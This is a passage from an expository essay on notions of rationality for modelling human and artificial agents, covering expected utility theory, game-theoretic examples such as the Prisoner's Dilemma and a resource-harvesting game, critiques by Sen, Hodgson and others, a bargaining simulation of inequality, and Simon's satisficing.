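# Notions of rationality beyond individual utility maximisation, for modelling human and artificial agents

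## The standard model: a rational agent maximises utility

In economics, game theory and much of artificial intelligence, a rational agent chooses whichever available option it expects to serve its preferences best. The usual shorthand is that the agent maximises its utility. The agent can be a shopper, a firm, a government or a program that trades shares, and it can want anything, as long as its preferences are consistent with one another and its choices follow from them. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality, which means choosing suitable means to one's goals, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory, the mathematical core of the model, as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality.

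Researchers who study agents living among other agents have proposed further notions of rationality. Some judge an option by whether its benefits are at least as great as its drawbacks. Others apply the term "rational" to groups, to behaviour that evolution produced without any reasoning, or to goals as well as means. These notions either build on the standard model or challenge it, and the model has more components than the phrase "maximises utility" suggests.

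### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The raw material is preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it ranks A at least as high as B. Two conditions turn a heap of such comparisons into an ordering:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent weakly prefers the first to the second, or the second to the first, or both. If both, it is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent weakly prefers A to B, and B to C, then it weakly prefers A to C.

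Completeness is the easier of the two to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing a world where two more people learn to read with one where two more people reach the age of sixty. It isn't obvious that a sensible person must rank them. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself.

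The money pump argument is a sharper defence of transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has A again but is thirty cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the cycle. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, and a collector who notices the pattern could stop.

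Intransitivity can also seem innocent. Suppose a drinker is offered a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between them, but clearly prefers the first, unsweetened cup to the sweetest. This intransitivity seems to come only from the limits of human taste. Economists mostly keep transitivity anyway, as an idealisation.

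If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, we can give every option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally good options get equal ones. Conversely, any preferences that can be numbered this way are complete and transitive. Such a numbering is called a utility function. The agent's preferences determine the numbers, so an option's higher utility does not explain why the agent prefers it.

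Nineteenth-century economists, by contrast, largely took utility to be a quantity of pleasure that people pursued. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early 1900s that nobody could measure that quantity accurately, and that social scientists should use only the order in which people rank their options. Utility in the modern sense therefore need not measure pleasure, money or self-interest. A nurse who gives away half her salary because she would rather do that than keep it is maximising her utility.

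### Choice under risk

Numbers that only show the order of outcomes are not enough to rank gambles, because the average value of a gamble depends on which numbers are arbitrarily chosen. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

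The remedy, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, is to measure strength of preference with gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4. The end points are conventional (with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4), but the relative distances are not.

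An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by the outcome's probability. Suppose the traveller must choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is worth 0.75 and the lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so she should take the lottery. If the chance of Cardiff were 70 per cent, the lottery would be worth 0.7 and she should choose Bangkok.

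Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a justification for ranking lotteries by expected utility. They proved that an agent's preferences fit this rule exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks outcome B between A and C, it considers some lottery over A and C exactly as good as B. Independence requires that when two lotteries share a component, the agent's preference between them depends only on the parts that differ.

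The most famous objection to independence came from the French economist Maurice Allais in the 1950s. In one version, a ticket is drawn from a hundred. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the remaining tickets paying nothing in both. Many of the same people now choose the gamble that pays $2,500.

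No utility function allows both choices. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 exceeds 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second implies the reverse. People who make both choices often see no error in them even after being shown the algebra. Whether this is a widespread and persistent form of irrationality, or independence is too strong a requirement, is still disputed.

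Agents usually have to act without being given the probabilities of different outcomes. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy a longer list of conditions acts as if it had its own probabilities and utilities and maximised the resulting expected utility. The model can therefore cover an agent that must guess what other agents will do.

These utilities cannot be compared between agents, a limit that becomes important when modelling groups. Two travellers may share every preference above, including the 3/4, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Adding their utilities, or claiming that one gained more than the other lost, requires assumptions that the theory does not supply.

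### Reading preferences off choices

Nobody can observe a preference directly, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices instead. If an agent takes X when it could have had Y, it counts as ranking X at least as high as Y. Economists call this revealed preference. The definition appeals to people who model machines or institutions because it applies to anything that makes choices and requires no view about minds. But choices also depend on beliefs and circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a polite dinner guest who declines the last apple in a bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange. Her choices seem contradictory unless "taking the last piece of fruit" counts as a different option from "taking an apple", and an observer has to know something about manners to see that distinction. Critics of Samuelson's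 programme hold that preferences are states of mind, which people have and machines lack. A middle position identifies a preference by its role in producing behaviour, and on that view a program can have one.

### A norm, a description and a design target

People use the word "rational" for three different jobs, and evidence that bears on one may not touch the others.

The model can be read as a norm for how people ought to choose or as a description of how they do choose, at least roughly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The axioms of number theory determine which sums are correct, while the psychology of arithmetic is about what children and adults actually do with numbers. A child's wrong answer is evidence about the child, not against the axioms. Similarly, people's choices in Allais's gambles count against expected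 utility as a description, whether or not they count against it as a norm.

Laboratory experiments have cast doubt on the descriptive claim. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on rationality reports growing lists of apparent violations of logic, probability and rational choice theory. Some psychologists therefore reject formal models of rationality as descriptions of thought. Others keep the models and build in the limits of human computation, a family of approaches known as bounded rationality. Rejecting the models entirely seems too quick, because people do make plans and carry them out step by step in light of what they believe, and a theory of thought has to explain that as well as the errors.

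The model's third job is to help engineers design artificial agents. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, survey how the field uses the word "rationality" and find no single definition, but a common one treats an agent as rational if it acts to achieve the best expected outcome. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, engineers use expected utility to decide what the program should do next. The computer scientist Stuart Russell distinguishes several versions of rationality by how far they allow for limited time and computing power, and all of them rest on maximising expected utility. A designer can write down the performance measure that the agent will then pursue, which an economist cannot do for a shopper.

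Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, base this third standard, a norm for machines, on a description of how people reason. They argue, roughly, that many AI researchers want machines to reason in a human-like way. Human reasoning supplies the only commonly acknowledged examples of rationality, people need to understand the machines they work with, and behaviour that is unpredictable or almost but not quite human unsettles them. But people regularly fall short of the norms of logic and probability, so a machine that met those norms perfectly would not reason as they do. The benchmark for the machine must therefore be how people reason, not how they ought to. Besold and Uckelman add that a perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

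The argument is valid for machines meant to resemble people, so its scope depends on how many machines fit that description. Besold and Uckelman exempt pocket calculators and AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner. The exemption is broader than these examples suggest, because building rational agents is a separate aim from building human-like ones and doesn't require reproducing human error. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report this distinction as part of a standard classification from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The appeal to comprehensibility is also too weak, since a calculator is perfectly comprehensible and nobody wants it to make human mistakes. The argument is still useful as a warning against carrying a definition of rationality from one field to another without checking what purpose it served in the first.

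Besold and Uckelman's second proposal is harder to accept. Since utilitarian ethics requires people to maximise utility, they would call an agent that merely maximises utility "ethical" and keep "rational" for something broader. But a utilitarian maximises the welfare of everyone affected, while a utility function in decision theory represents one agent's preferences, so a thief with consistent preferences also maximises utility.

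### The Prisoner's Dilemma

So far, the agent's results have depended only on its own choices and chance. Game theory applies the model to agents whose results also depend on one another's choices. Its best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). The table gives the payoffs in utility, with Row's payoff first.

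| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does, so it is said to dominate cooperating. The same is true for Column. Two rational players therefore defect and get 1 each.

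Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A player who switched to cooperating would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

An outcome is Pareto-better than another if at least one agent is better off and none is worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-better than mutual defection, since both players get 3 instead of 1. It is not Pareto-better than the outcome in which only Row defects, because Row would get 2 less. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that has a Pareto-better alternative, and it is the one that rational players reach. None of these judgements requires comparing one player's utility with the other's.

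The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are utilities, so they already include whatever the players care about, including each other. Two prisoners who cared enough about each other's sentences would have different payoffs and so be playing a different game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), agents with goals of any kind can end up worse off by each pursuing them rationally.

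The prisoner's dilemma began as a test of the theory. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into constant defection, and Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games. John Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds make a different game from a single one, because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves. He was right, since the dilemma in its pure form is played only once.

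### Two harvesters

The Prisoner's Dilemma gives each agent only two moves, but in many shared problems agents choose an amount. In a slightly richer game, two agents draw on one resource, such as a fishery, and choose at the same time how much to take. The first takes x units and the second takes y. Each unit is worth 12 − x − y, so its value falls as the total taken rises. The first agent earns x(12 − x − y) and the second earns y(12 − x − y). Each cares only about its own earnings, so we can treat earnings as utility.

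Suppose the first agent expects the second to take a fixed amount y. Its earnings are then (12 − y)x − x². These rise with x until 12 − y − 2x = 0, where harvesting slightly more adds nothing. Its best reply is therefore x = (12 − y)/2. By symmetry, the second agent's best reply is y = (12 − x)/2. In equilibrium both equations hold, so x = y = 4. Each unit is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, and each agent earns 16.

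If the two agents together take an amount h, they earn a total of h(12 − h), which is greatest at h = 6. If they split this evenly, each takes 3, each unit is worth 6, and each agent earns 18, which is Pareto-better than the equilibrium. But this split is unstable, because the best reply to a partner who takes 3 is to take (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5, which earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 and leaves the partner with 13.5. The table shows the first agent's earnings for these three amounts.

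| First agent takes | Second takes 3 | Second takes 4 | Second takes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 18 | 15 | 13.5 |
| **4** | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| **4.5** | 20.25 | 15.75 | 13.5 |

If the agents could take only 3 or 4, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 20, 18, 16 and 15, and taking 4 would dominate. In the full game no amount dominates. For instance, against a partner who takes 6, taking 3 earns 9 and taking 4 earns only 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game an equilibrium Prisoner's Dilemma, meaning that the worse outcome is the only equilibrium even though no dominant choice leads there. A prisoner can see that he should defect from his own payoffs alone, but a harvester also needs an expectation about its partner, and gets to 4 by reasoning that the partner is working out a best reply as well.

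Individual rationality, the choice that best serves one's own utility given what one expects others to do, thus brings two harvesters to 16 each when 18 each was available, though neither has miscalculated. Someone who still feels that something went wrong can question four parts of the model. The first is the standard by which a harvester who earns 18 counts as irrational just because 20.25 was possible. The second is whether the choice is supposed to be rational for each harvester or for the pair. The third is the process by which agents arrive at their harvests, since real ones may copy, inherit or stumble on an amount without solving any equation. The fourth is the agents' goals, since the calculation assumes that each harvester wants only its own catch, whether or not that goal is sensible.

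## What the standard model leaves out when agents live among others

Defenders of the standard model can correctly reply that it does not require each of the two harvesters to want only its own catch. That was an assumption about these particular agents, and harvesters who cared about each other would take different amounts. Critics and defenders disagree about whether this flexibility is a strength or an evasion.

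### Measurable payoffs and unobservable utility

In *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory* (2012), the economist Geoffrey Hodgson separates two claims that often go under the same name. The first is that people maximise payoffs, meaning explicit rewards, usually money, whose expected worth the players and the researcher both know. The second is that people maximise utility. He argues that the first claim is false and that the second can't be tested.

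Some evidence against payoff maximisation comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the second accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept the smallest possible offer, and a first player who knew this would offer no more. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in many different societies and found that people rarely played this way, and that their play varied a good deal between cultures. Some economists reply that people come close to maximising payoffs when the stakes are high and they have time to learn the game. Hodgson grants that behaviour in some field experiments is closer to payoff maximisation than in laboratory experiments, which he takes as a sign that the social setting matters.

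When people's choices don't maximise money, defenders of the standard model usually say that they maximise utility instead. Someone who prefers a certain $10 to a 2 per cent chance of $1,000 is turning down a gamble worth $20 on average. If they dislike risk, they may still be maximising expected utility. Hodgson argues that such a defence is always available. A diner who picks steak over fish one week and fish over steak the next may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. Someone who seems to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X made those three choices at different times, and Z may not have been quite the same thing on both occasions. No two situations are identical, so no record of choices can prove that a person was inconsistent.

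The harvesting game shows how easy the fitting is. Suppose each harvester values its partner's earnings at *a* times its own. The first harvester then maximises x(12 − x − y) + *a*y(12 − x − y), and its best reply is x = (12 − (1 + *a*)y)/2. If both have the same weight, in equilibrium each takes 12/(3 + *a*), so some weight fits any equal positive amount they take. Selfish harvesters, with *a* = 0, take 4 each, as before. If an observer sees them take 3.75 each, a weight of 0.2 fits. If they take 5 each, a weight of −0.6 fits, and the observer can call them spiteful.

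However, the weight is fixed once the observer has fitted it. If 0.2 is a lasting trait, a harvester whose partner is sure to take 3 should take (12 − 1.2 × 3)/2 = 4.2. If it takes 3 instead, some part of the account is wrong. Hodgson would say, correctly, that such a mistake can refute only the added assumption that the weight stays constant, never the claim that the harvester maximises utility. But he also accepts that every science needs some untestable assumptions, such as the principle that every event has a cause.

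His more serious charge is that utility maximisation explains nothing. One could say that the chicken crossed the road to maximise its utility, but that gives no information about chickens or roads. In the harvesting example, the weight alone explains the behaviour, and a theory of where such weights come from would have to draw on psychology and culture.

Hodgson may overstate how little the requirement of consistency rules out. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the standard model, but in *Rational Fools* (1977) he argued that observed choices could in principle contradict it, and that economists can derive surprisingly strong conclusions about consumer demand from consistency alone. He conceded that the model is hard to test because people like variety and their tastes change. He guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory untestable, some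 who thought it testable and so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false. Herbert Gintis, who worked with Henrich on the ultimatum experiments, builds on consistency but gives up payoff maximisation. In his account, a player who refuses an insulting offer is maximising a utility function that includes more than money.

### The motives that modellers import

If utility can represent any motive, a modeller who makes agents selfish has made a choice. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi complained that modellers keep making this choice without noticing. He was speaking on a panel about multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs or robots that act in a shared environment (panel report in Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998, *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*).

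Decision theory, Castelfranchi argues, should be an empty shell. It is a method for choosing well given some motives, and the motives can be money, art, approval or the good of a group. An altruistic agent may be less competitive than a selfish one, but it is no less rational. Economists and game theorists all say that this is obvious, he adds, and then bring in profit and selfishness along with the mathematics. (He also thinks that an agent pursuing particular goals reasons differently from one that maximises utility across all of them, which is a separate claim.)

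The history that Sen tells supports him, because it shows that selfishness was part of the question economists were asking. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth declared that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. He didn't believe this of people in general, and described the typical person of his century as an "impure egoist". But he thought the principle was close enough to the truth in war and trade, and he was working on an old question about whether self-seeking individuals could bring about the general good. Sen finds the same thing in a 1971 textbook by Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, which examines whether an economy run on self-interest and price signals could be orderly. Assuming selfishness makes sense when answering that question, but much less sense when studying families, friendships or teams of robots.

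All of this counts against modellers, who can easily write other motives into the utility function. A defender can add that the formal framework makes imported motives easier to catch, because a modeller has to write down what each agent wants, what it knows and what it can do. Anyone who reads x(12 − x − y) can see that it omits the partner's earnings, add them and solve the game again. An equally strong assumption might go unnoticed for decades in a theory stated only in words about solidarity or community. The common framework also lets researchers in different fields compare their results, because they have all specified their agents in the same way.

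Scott Moss, who builds simulations of social systems, thinks that requiring agents to maximise utility makes modellers leave out too much. *The Cost of Rational Agency* examines a simulated information market that IBM researchers designed. A source issues one article at a time, brokers buy it, and consumers pay the brokers for articles they want. Brokers and consumers maximise expected utility. The IBM team acknowledged that the model ignores articles that belong to several categories, overlaps in content between articles, and differences between consumers. Moss suspects that the team accepted these restrictions to keep the mathematics manageable, though they didn't say so.

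Moss instead assumes that agents stay in the market only if they can pay for what they buy, and that they would rather stay than leave. Without specifying a utility function, he derives the general result that a middleman can trade profitably only if the gap between its buying and selling prices is smaller than the trading costs it saves its suppliers and customers. His agents still prefer some outcomes to others, and look for lower costs and higher revenue. Moss has therefore shown that a modeller can assume much less individual rationality than economists usually do, but not that a modeller can assume none.

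### Sympathy and commitment

Concern for others is easy to write into a utility function, as the weight *a* shows, but Sen's main argument is about a motive that is harder to include. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, describe the argument as depending on a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that affects one's own welfare, as when knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick. You act from commitment if the knowledge doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. A person who acts from commitment may choose something that is worse for her, which much of economics assumes doesn't happen.

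Suppose Ana and Ben fish in separate lakes, each with a partner who takes 3 units of fish. Ana and Ben would each earn the most by taking 4.5, but both take 3. Ana does so because she cares about her partner's earnings as much as her own. Ben does not care about his partner's earnings, but he thinks 3 is his fair share and keeps to it. One season, faulty scales cause Ana and Ben to take 4.5 without knowing it. Each earns 20.25 instead of 18, and each partner earns 13.5. When they find out, Ana is sorry because she and her partner together earned 33.75 instead of 36, while Ben is pleased to have the extra money.

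A single ranking can describe both what Ana would choose and how well off she feels. It can't do both for Ben, because he is pleased with an outcome he would never have chosen. A ranking that places this outcome below the even split describes his choices correctly but his welfare wrongly, and a ranking that places it above does the opposite.

Sen thinks economists ask too much of a single preference ranking. They expect it to represent a person's interests and welfare, summarise what the person thinks ought to be done, and describe what the person actually does. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", even if their choices were consistent.

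John Harsanyi, another economist, had already given each person two rankings, one for personal preferences and one for ethical ones, but no way to choose when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), an essay on the proposal, gives the example of someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food but wishes she didn't. She would rather have a ranking that puts the vegetarian dish first, and she may order that dish for that reason. Similarly, Ben might prefer the harvests that earn him more but wish he ranked harvests by fairness.

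A defender of the standard model can reply by describing the outcomes more finely. Earning 20.25 by deliberately taking more than one's share is a different outcome from earning 20.25 because the scales were faulty, just as taking the last apple in the bowl was different from taking an apple. A single ranking of these finer outcomes can fit all of Ben's choices, so the reply works if the aim is to predict them. But it means no longer treating choice as a measure of welfare, as economists do when they judge a policy by how far people get what they would choose. An economist who inferred Ben's welfare from his choices would conclude that a law against taking 4.5 doesn't make him worse off, although he would be richer if he broke it. This is a problem for one of the model's most common uses but not for its formal core, because modern decision theory doesn't claim that utility measures welfare.

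Rankings of rankings are also incomplete, because they represent a conflict between what people want and what they would like to want, but not which side wins. The reluctant lamb-eater may be sincere and still order the lamb. *Amartya Sen's commitments* acknowledges that there is no good theory of how principles, identity, fairness and self-interest combine to produce a decision. Sen accepted that researchers cannot find out how much commitment matters from choices alone, and would also need introspection and discussion. Economists who adopted revealed preference to avoid that kind of evidence are unlikely to welcome it.

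### Preferences fixed in advance

In a standard game, each agent's utility function stays fixed. *Economics and Ethics*, a discussion of Sen's work, criticises economists for deriving the social from the individual and allowing no feedback in the other direction. Suppose two selfish harvesters work side by side for twenty years and gradually become friends. As they do, the weight *a* rises from 0 towards 1, and the equilibrium harvest falls from 4 each towards 3. The model gives the right harvest for every weight, but it has no mechanism by which working together could change the weight.

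The economist Gary Becker answered this by treating people as if they were born with an elaborate set of underlying preferences that never changes, and describing growing up as gradually learning what those preferences are. On his view, the two harvesters discovered over twenty years that they had always been disposed to like a partner of this sort. Hodgson objects that such a set of preferences can be made to fit any life story. He also thinks the idea of inborn, unchanging preferences conflicts with neuroscience, since the brain forms many of its connections after birth, in ways that depend on a person's surroundings.

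A more modest defence than Becker's is that preferences are stable enough over a short interaction, and that a modeller studying longer periods can add a rule for how preferences change.

A model of a single harvesting season doesn't need to include friendship. But when a modeller adds a rule to the standard model to account for social behaviour, that rule explains the behaviour, and it doesn't follow from utility maximisation. Some theorists let an agent's preferences depend on those of the people around it. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, Sen later went further and defined rationality as subjecting one's choices, including one's goals and values, to reasoned scrutiny.

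### Does a theory of society need rational individuals?

The panel on multi-agent systems also debated whether to start with individuals. The panellists were Castelfranchi, the game theorist Ken Binmore, and the computer scientists James Doran and Michael Wooldridge, though the report prints no separate answers from Wooldridge. One question drew on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that societies have properties that nobody can explain by examining their members. If he was right, designers of multi-agent systems might need a theory of social rationality as well as one of individual choice.

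Binmore answered that Durkheim was "hopelessly wrong". He argued that what look like irreducible social facts are conventions by which people coordinate on one of the many equilibria of the game their society plays. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching sides alone, and driving on the right would be one too. Binmore also said that we cannot define an equilibrium without a theory of individual action.

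It is hard to dispute that the definition of a Nash equilibrium needs some account of what counts as a gain for an individual. But it doesn't require individuals who calculate, and it doesn't settle which equilibrium a society will reach. Binmore himself said that a society is defined by the equilibrium that its history has taught it to operate. Someone who knew everything about the preferences of British and French drivers, but nothing about the past, could not work out which of them drive on the left. So a good deal more of Durkheim's position is defensible than Binmore's tone suggests.

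Doran, who was also interested in archaeology and anthropology, agreed that a theory of individual rationality was not enough, but he suspected that any theory of social rationality would build in one culture's idea of what is rational. He therefore wanted a theory of societies that does not start from rationality. It might use concepts such as role, norm, collective ideology and emotional energy, and researchers would discover which concepts they needed by experimenting with artificial societies (computer simulations of many interacting agents). Doran accepted that each level of a simulated society may be fully determined by the level below it, but he argued that a description of the lower level may not contain the concepts needed to understand the higher one.

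This is a reasonable research method, but a programmer still has to give the agents some rule for choosing what to do. A rule other than rational choice can carry cultural assumptions just as easily.

Castelfranchi thought that the relation between individuals and society was a problem whether or not the individuals were rational. Social patterns emerge from what individuals do, and sometimes people become partly aware of them. The patterns then influence how people think and behave, which he called "immergence". In the harvesting game, a custom of taking 3 might start by accident and then lead newcomers to regard 3 as the proper amount. He also pointed out that much human cooperation is unintended.

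The panel then considered whether agents need to think about society's interests. Binmore rejected both Margaret Thatcher's remark that there are only individuals and the playwright J. B. Priestley's view that we are all responsible for each other. He said a workable society can't depend on people being saints, so only equilibria can last. Castelfranchi said a designer can make self-directed agents serve a group by changing their incentives or by giving them motives that include the group.

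Both methods work on the harvesters. If an authority charges a tax of 3 on each unit, each harvester earns x(9 − x − y) after tax, and in equilibrium each takes 3. The authority collects 18 and can return a flat 9 to each harvester, leaving each with 18. Alternatively, the designer can set *a* = 1, so that each cares about the other's earnings as much as its own. Taking 3 is then a best reply to a partner who takes 3. The tax works on any harvesters that want money, but someone has to measure the catch. Setting *a* avoids that, but the designer has to be able to shape motives, which is easier with software than with people. Castelfranchi noted that human societies use both methods and wanted experiments to find out where each works better.

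### A simulation of bargaining and inequality

Drivers don't mind which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. In some other games with several equilibria, each agent wants a different one. *Rationality in context* (Klein, Marx and Scheller, 2020) uses a computer simulation of such a game to argue that inequality can arise among rational agents with equal mental and physical ability.

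Two agents bargain over a resource worth 4 in each round. Each demands either 3 or 1. If both demand 3, they get nothing and try again in the next round. If one demands 3 and the other 1, each gets what it demanded, and they keep that division for the rest of the match. If both demand 1, each gets 2 per round. An agent's toughness is the number of failed rounds it will sit through before lowering its demand. In a ten-round match between agents with toughness 2 and 5, neither earns anything in the first two rounds. Over the other eight, the agent that gave in earns 8 and its opponent 24. If the less tough agent had given in at once, it would have earned 10 and its opponent 30.

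Agents learn from experience how tough others tend to be, but they don't all learn equally much. An agent that outlasts its opponent finds out exactly how tough the opponent was. An agent that gives in first finds out only that the opponent was tougher. The population contains twenty agents of each of five types:

- **MaxEU** chooses the toughness with the highest expected earnings, given its current beliefs about others.
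- **Maximin** always gives in at once.
- **Maximax** never gives in.
- **Experimenter** acts like MaxEU 90 per cent of the time and like Maximax the other 10 per cent.
- **Increase–decrease** becomes one round tougher after winning and one round less tough after losing.

The simulation pairs these hundred agents at random for matches of 10 to 20 rounds, then pairs them again, for 1,000 rounds in all. Klein and colleagues ran it a hundred times for each combination of settings.

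Maximin earned by far the least. More surprisingly, Experimenter earned more than MaxEU in every setting Klein and colleagues tried. MaxEU often gives in before its toughest opponents do, so it never learns how long they would have held out, and it comes to underestimate the payoff from toughness. To check this explanation, Klein and colleagues added a type that behaves exactly like Experimenter but ignores what it learns in the matches where it refuses to give in. This type did worse than Experimenter, and the difference must come from what Experimenter learns in those matches.

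The simulation by Klein and colleagues shows that maximising expected earnings one match at a time can be a bad way to maximise them in the long run. Their conclusion is broader than this result. They conclude that maximising expected utility is not an adequate account of rationality, and that a better one would include standards for gathering evidence. But MaxEU maximises its expected earnings in the next match only. An agent that maximised its expected earnings over the whole thousand rounds would count what it could learn from a match as a benefit, and would sometimes hold out for that reason. Experimenter is a rough version of that agent.

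In a second experiment, agents also had to pay a cost of living each round. The simulation removed agents that ran out of money and replaced each with a copy of a survivor. When the cost was between 0.3 and about 1.1 per round, Maximin agents survived best, although they accumulated the least wealth, because they reliably earned at least 1 per round. Above about 1.2, that income no longer covered the cost of living, and most Maximin agents disappeared. The best strategy for accumulating wealth can therefore differ from the best strategy for surviving.

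A third experiment gave some agents an extra 50 at the start. These rich agents could survive a long run of failed bargains, so they did not need to play safe. Among the poor, Maximin agents were again the most likely to survive at moderate costs, so agents who always gave in made up a large share of the surviving poor. By the end, the average gap between rich and poor had grown from 50 to 85, and the rich had become tougher bargainers than the poor on average.

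This is good evidence that a gap in wealth can widen when nobody is more able than anyone else. A poor agent that always gives in may be acting sensibly for its position, so its low earnings don't prove poor judgement. But the gap of 50 was there from the start, so this experiment shows existing inequality growing. In the first experiment, agents did start equal and end unequal, but they followed different strategies, and only a fifth of them were simple maximisers of expected utility. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a population made up entirely of such maximisers would become unequal in the same way.

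### Selfishness, maximisation and individualism

These complaints challenge different assumptions. The ultimatum experiments and Castelfranchi's warning about imported motives count against the assumption that agents are selfish, and a modeller can fully answer them by changing the utility function.

Hodgson's charge that maximisation is empty, Sen's case for commitment and the poor results of MaxEU all raise the question of whether picking the top option from a single ranking, one choice at a time, is a good account of what a rational agent does. Describing outcomes in more detail and looking further ahead answer much of this criticism, but each makes the theory harder to test and harder for an agent with limited time and computing power to follow.

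Doran's doubts and the missing feedback from society to preferences are objections to individualism, the practice of explaining social outcomes by starting from separate agents with given preferences. Changing what the agents want doesn't remove this problem, as the harvesting game shows. Suppose both harvesters care about each other's earnings as much as their own. Each then wants the total harvest to be 6, so if it expects its partner to take y, it takes 6 − y. Any split of 6 is an equilibrium, whether 3 and 3, 2 and 4, or 1 and 5. But if each expects the other to take 2, both take 4 and earn 16 each, the same as the selfish pair.

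## Comparative rationality: an option is good enough when its gains match its costs

A harvester whose partner takes 3 can earn 20.25 by taking 4.5. If it takes 3 instead and earns 18, that is a mistake under the standard model, even if 18 is plenty and working out the best harvest would have taken all day. Some theorists find this too strict and think a rational agent may settle for an option that is good enough. They then need a definition of "good enough" that doesn't cover whatever the agent happens to choose.

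### Simon's satisficing

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly calculating agent of economic theory with one whose behaviour fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. He later called this idea bounded rationality. One of his examples was chess, where a player could in principle find the best move by tracing every line of play to its end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Exact calculation is also unlikely to work for less constrained decisions, such as choosing a career.

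Simon's alternative was satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, looks at its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone who needs a hotel for a conference and books the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast.

This saves her a lot of work, but it has drawbacks. A room at $149 is as good to her as one at $100. A rewards programme makes no difference, because she didn't put it on her list. She will turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away, since no saving can make up for the extra mile. She may end up in a barely satisfactory room at the top of her price range.

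Aspirations can change during the search. In a version by the economist Reinhard Selten, the agent has a separate aspiration for each goal and raises or lowers these aspirations as it learns what is feasible.

### Adding the cost of thinking to the utility function

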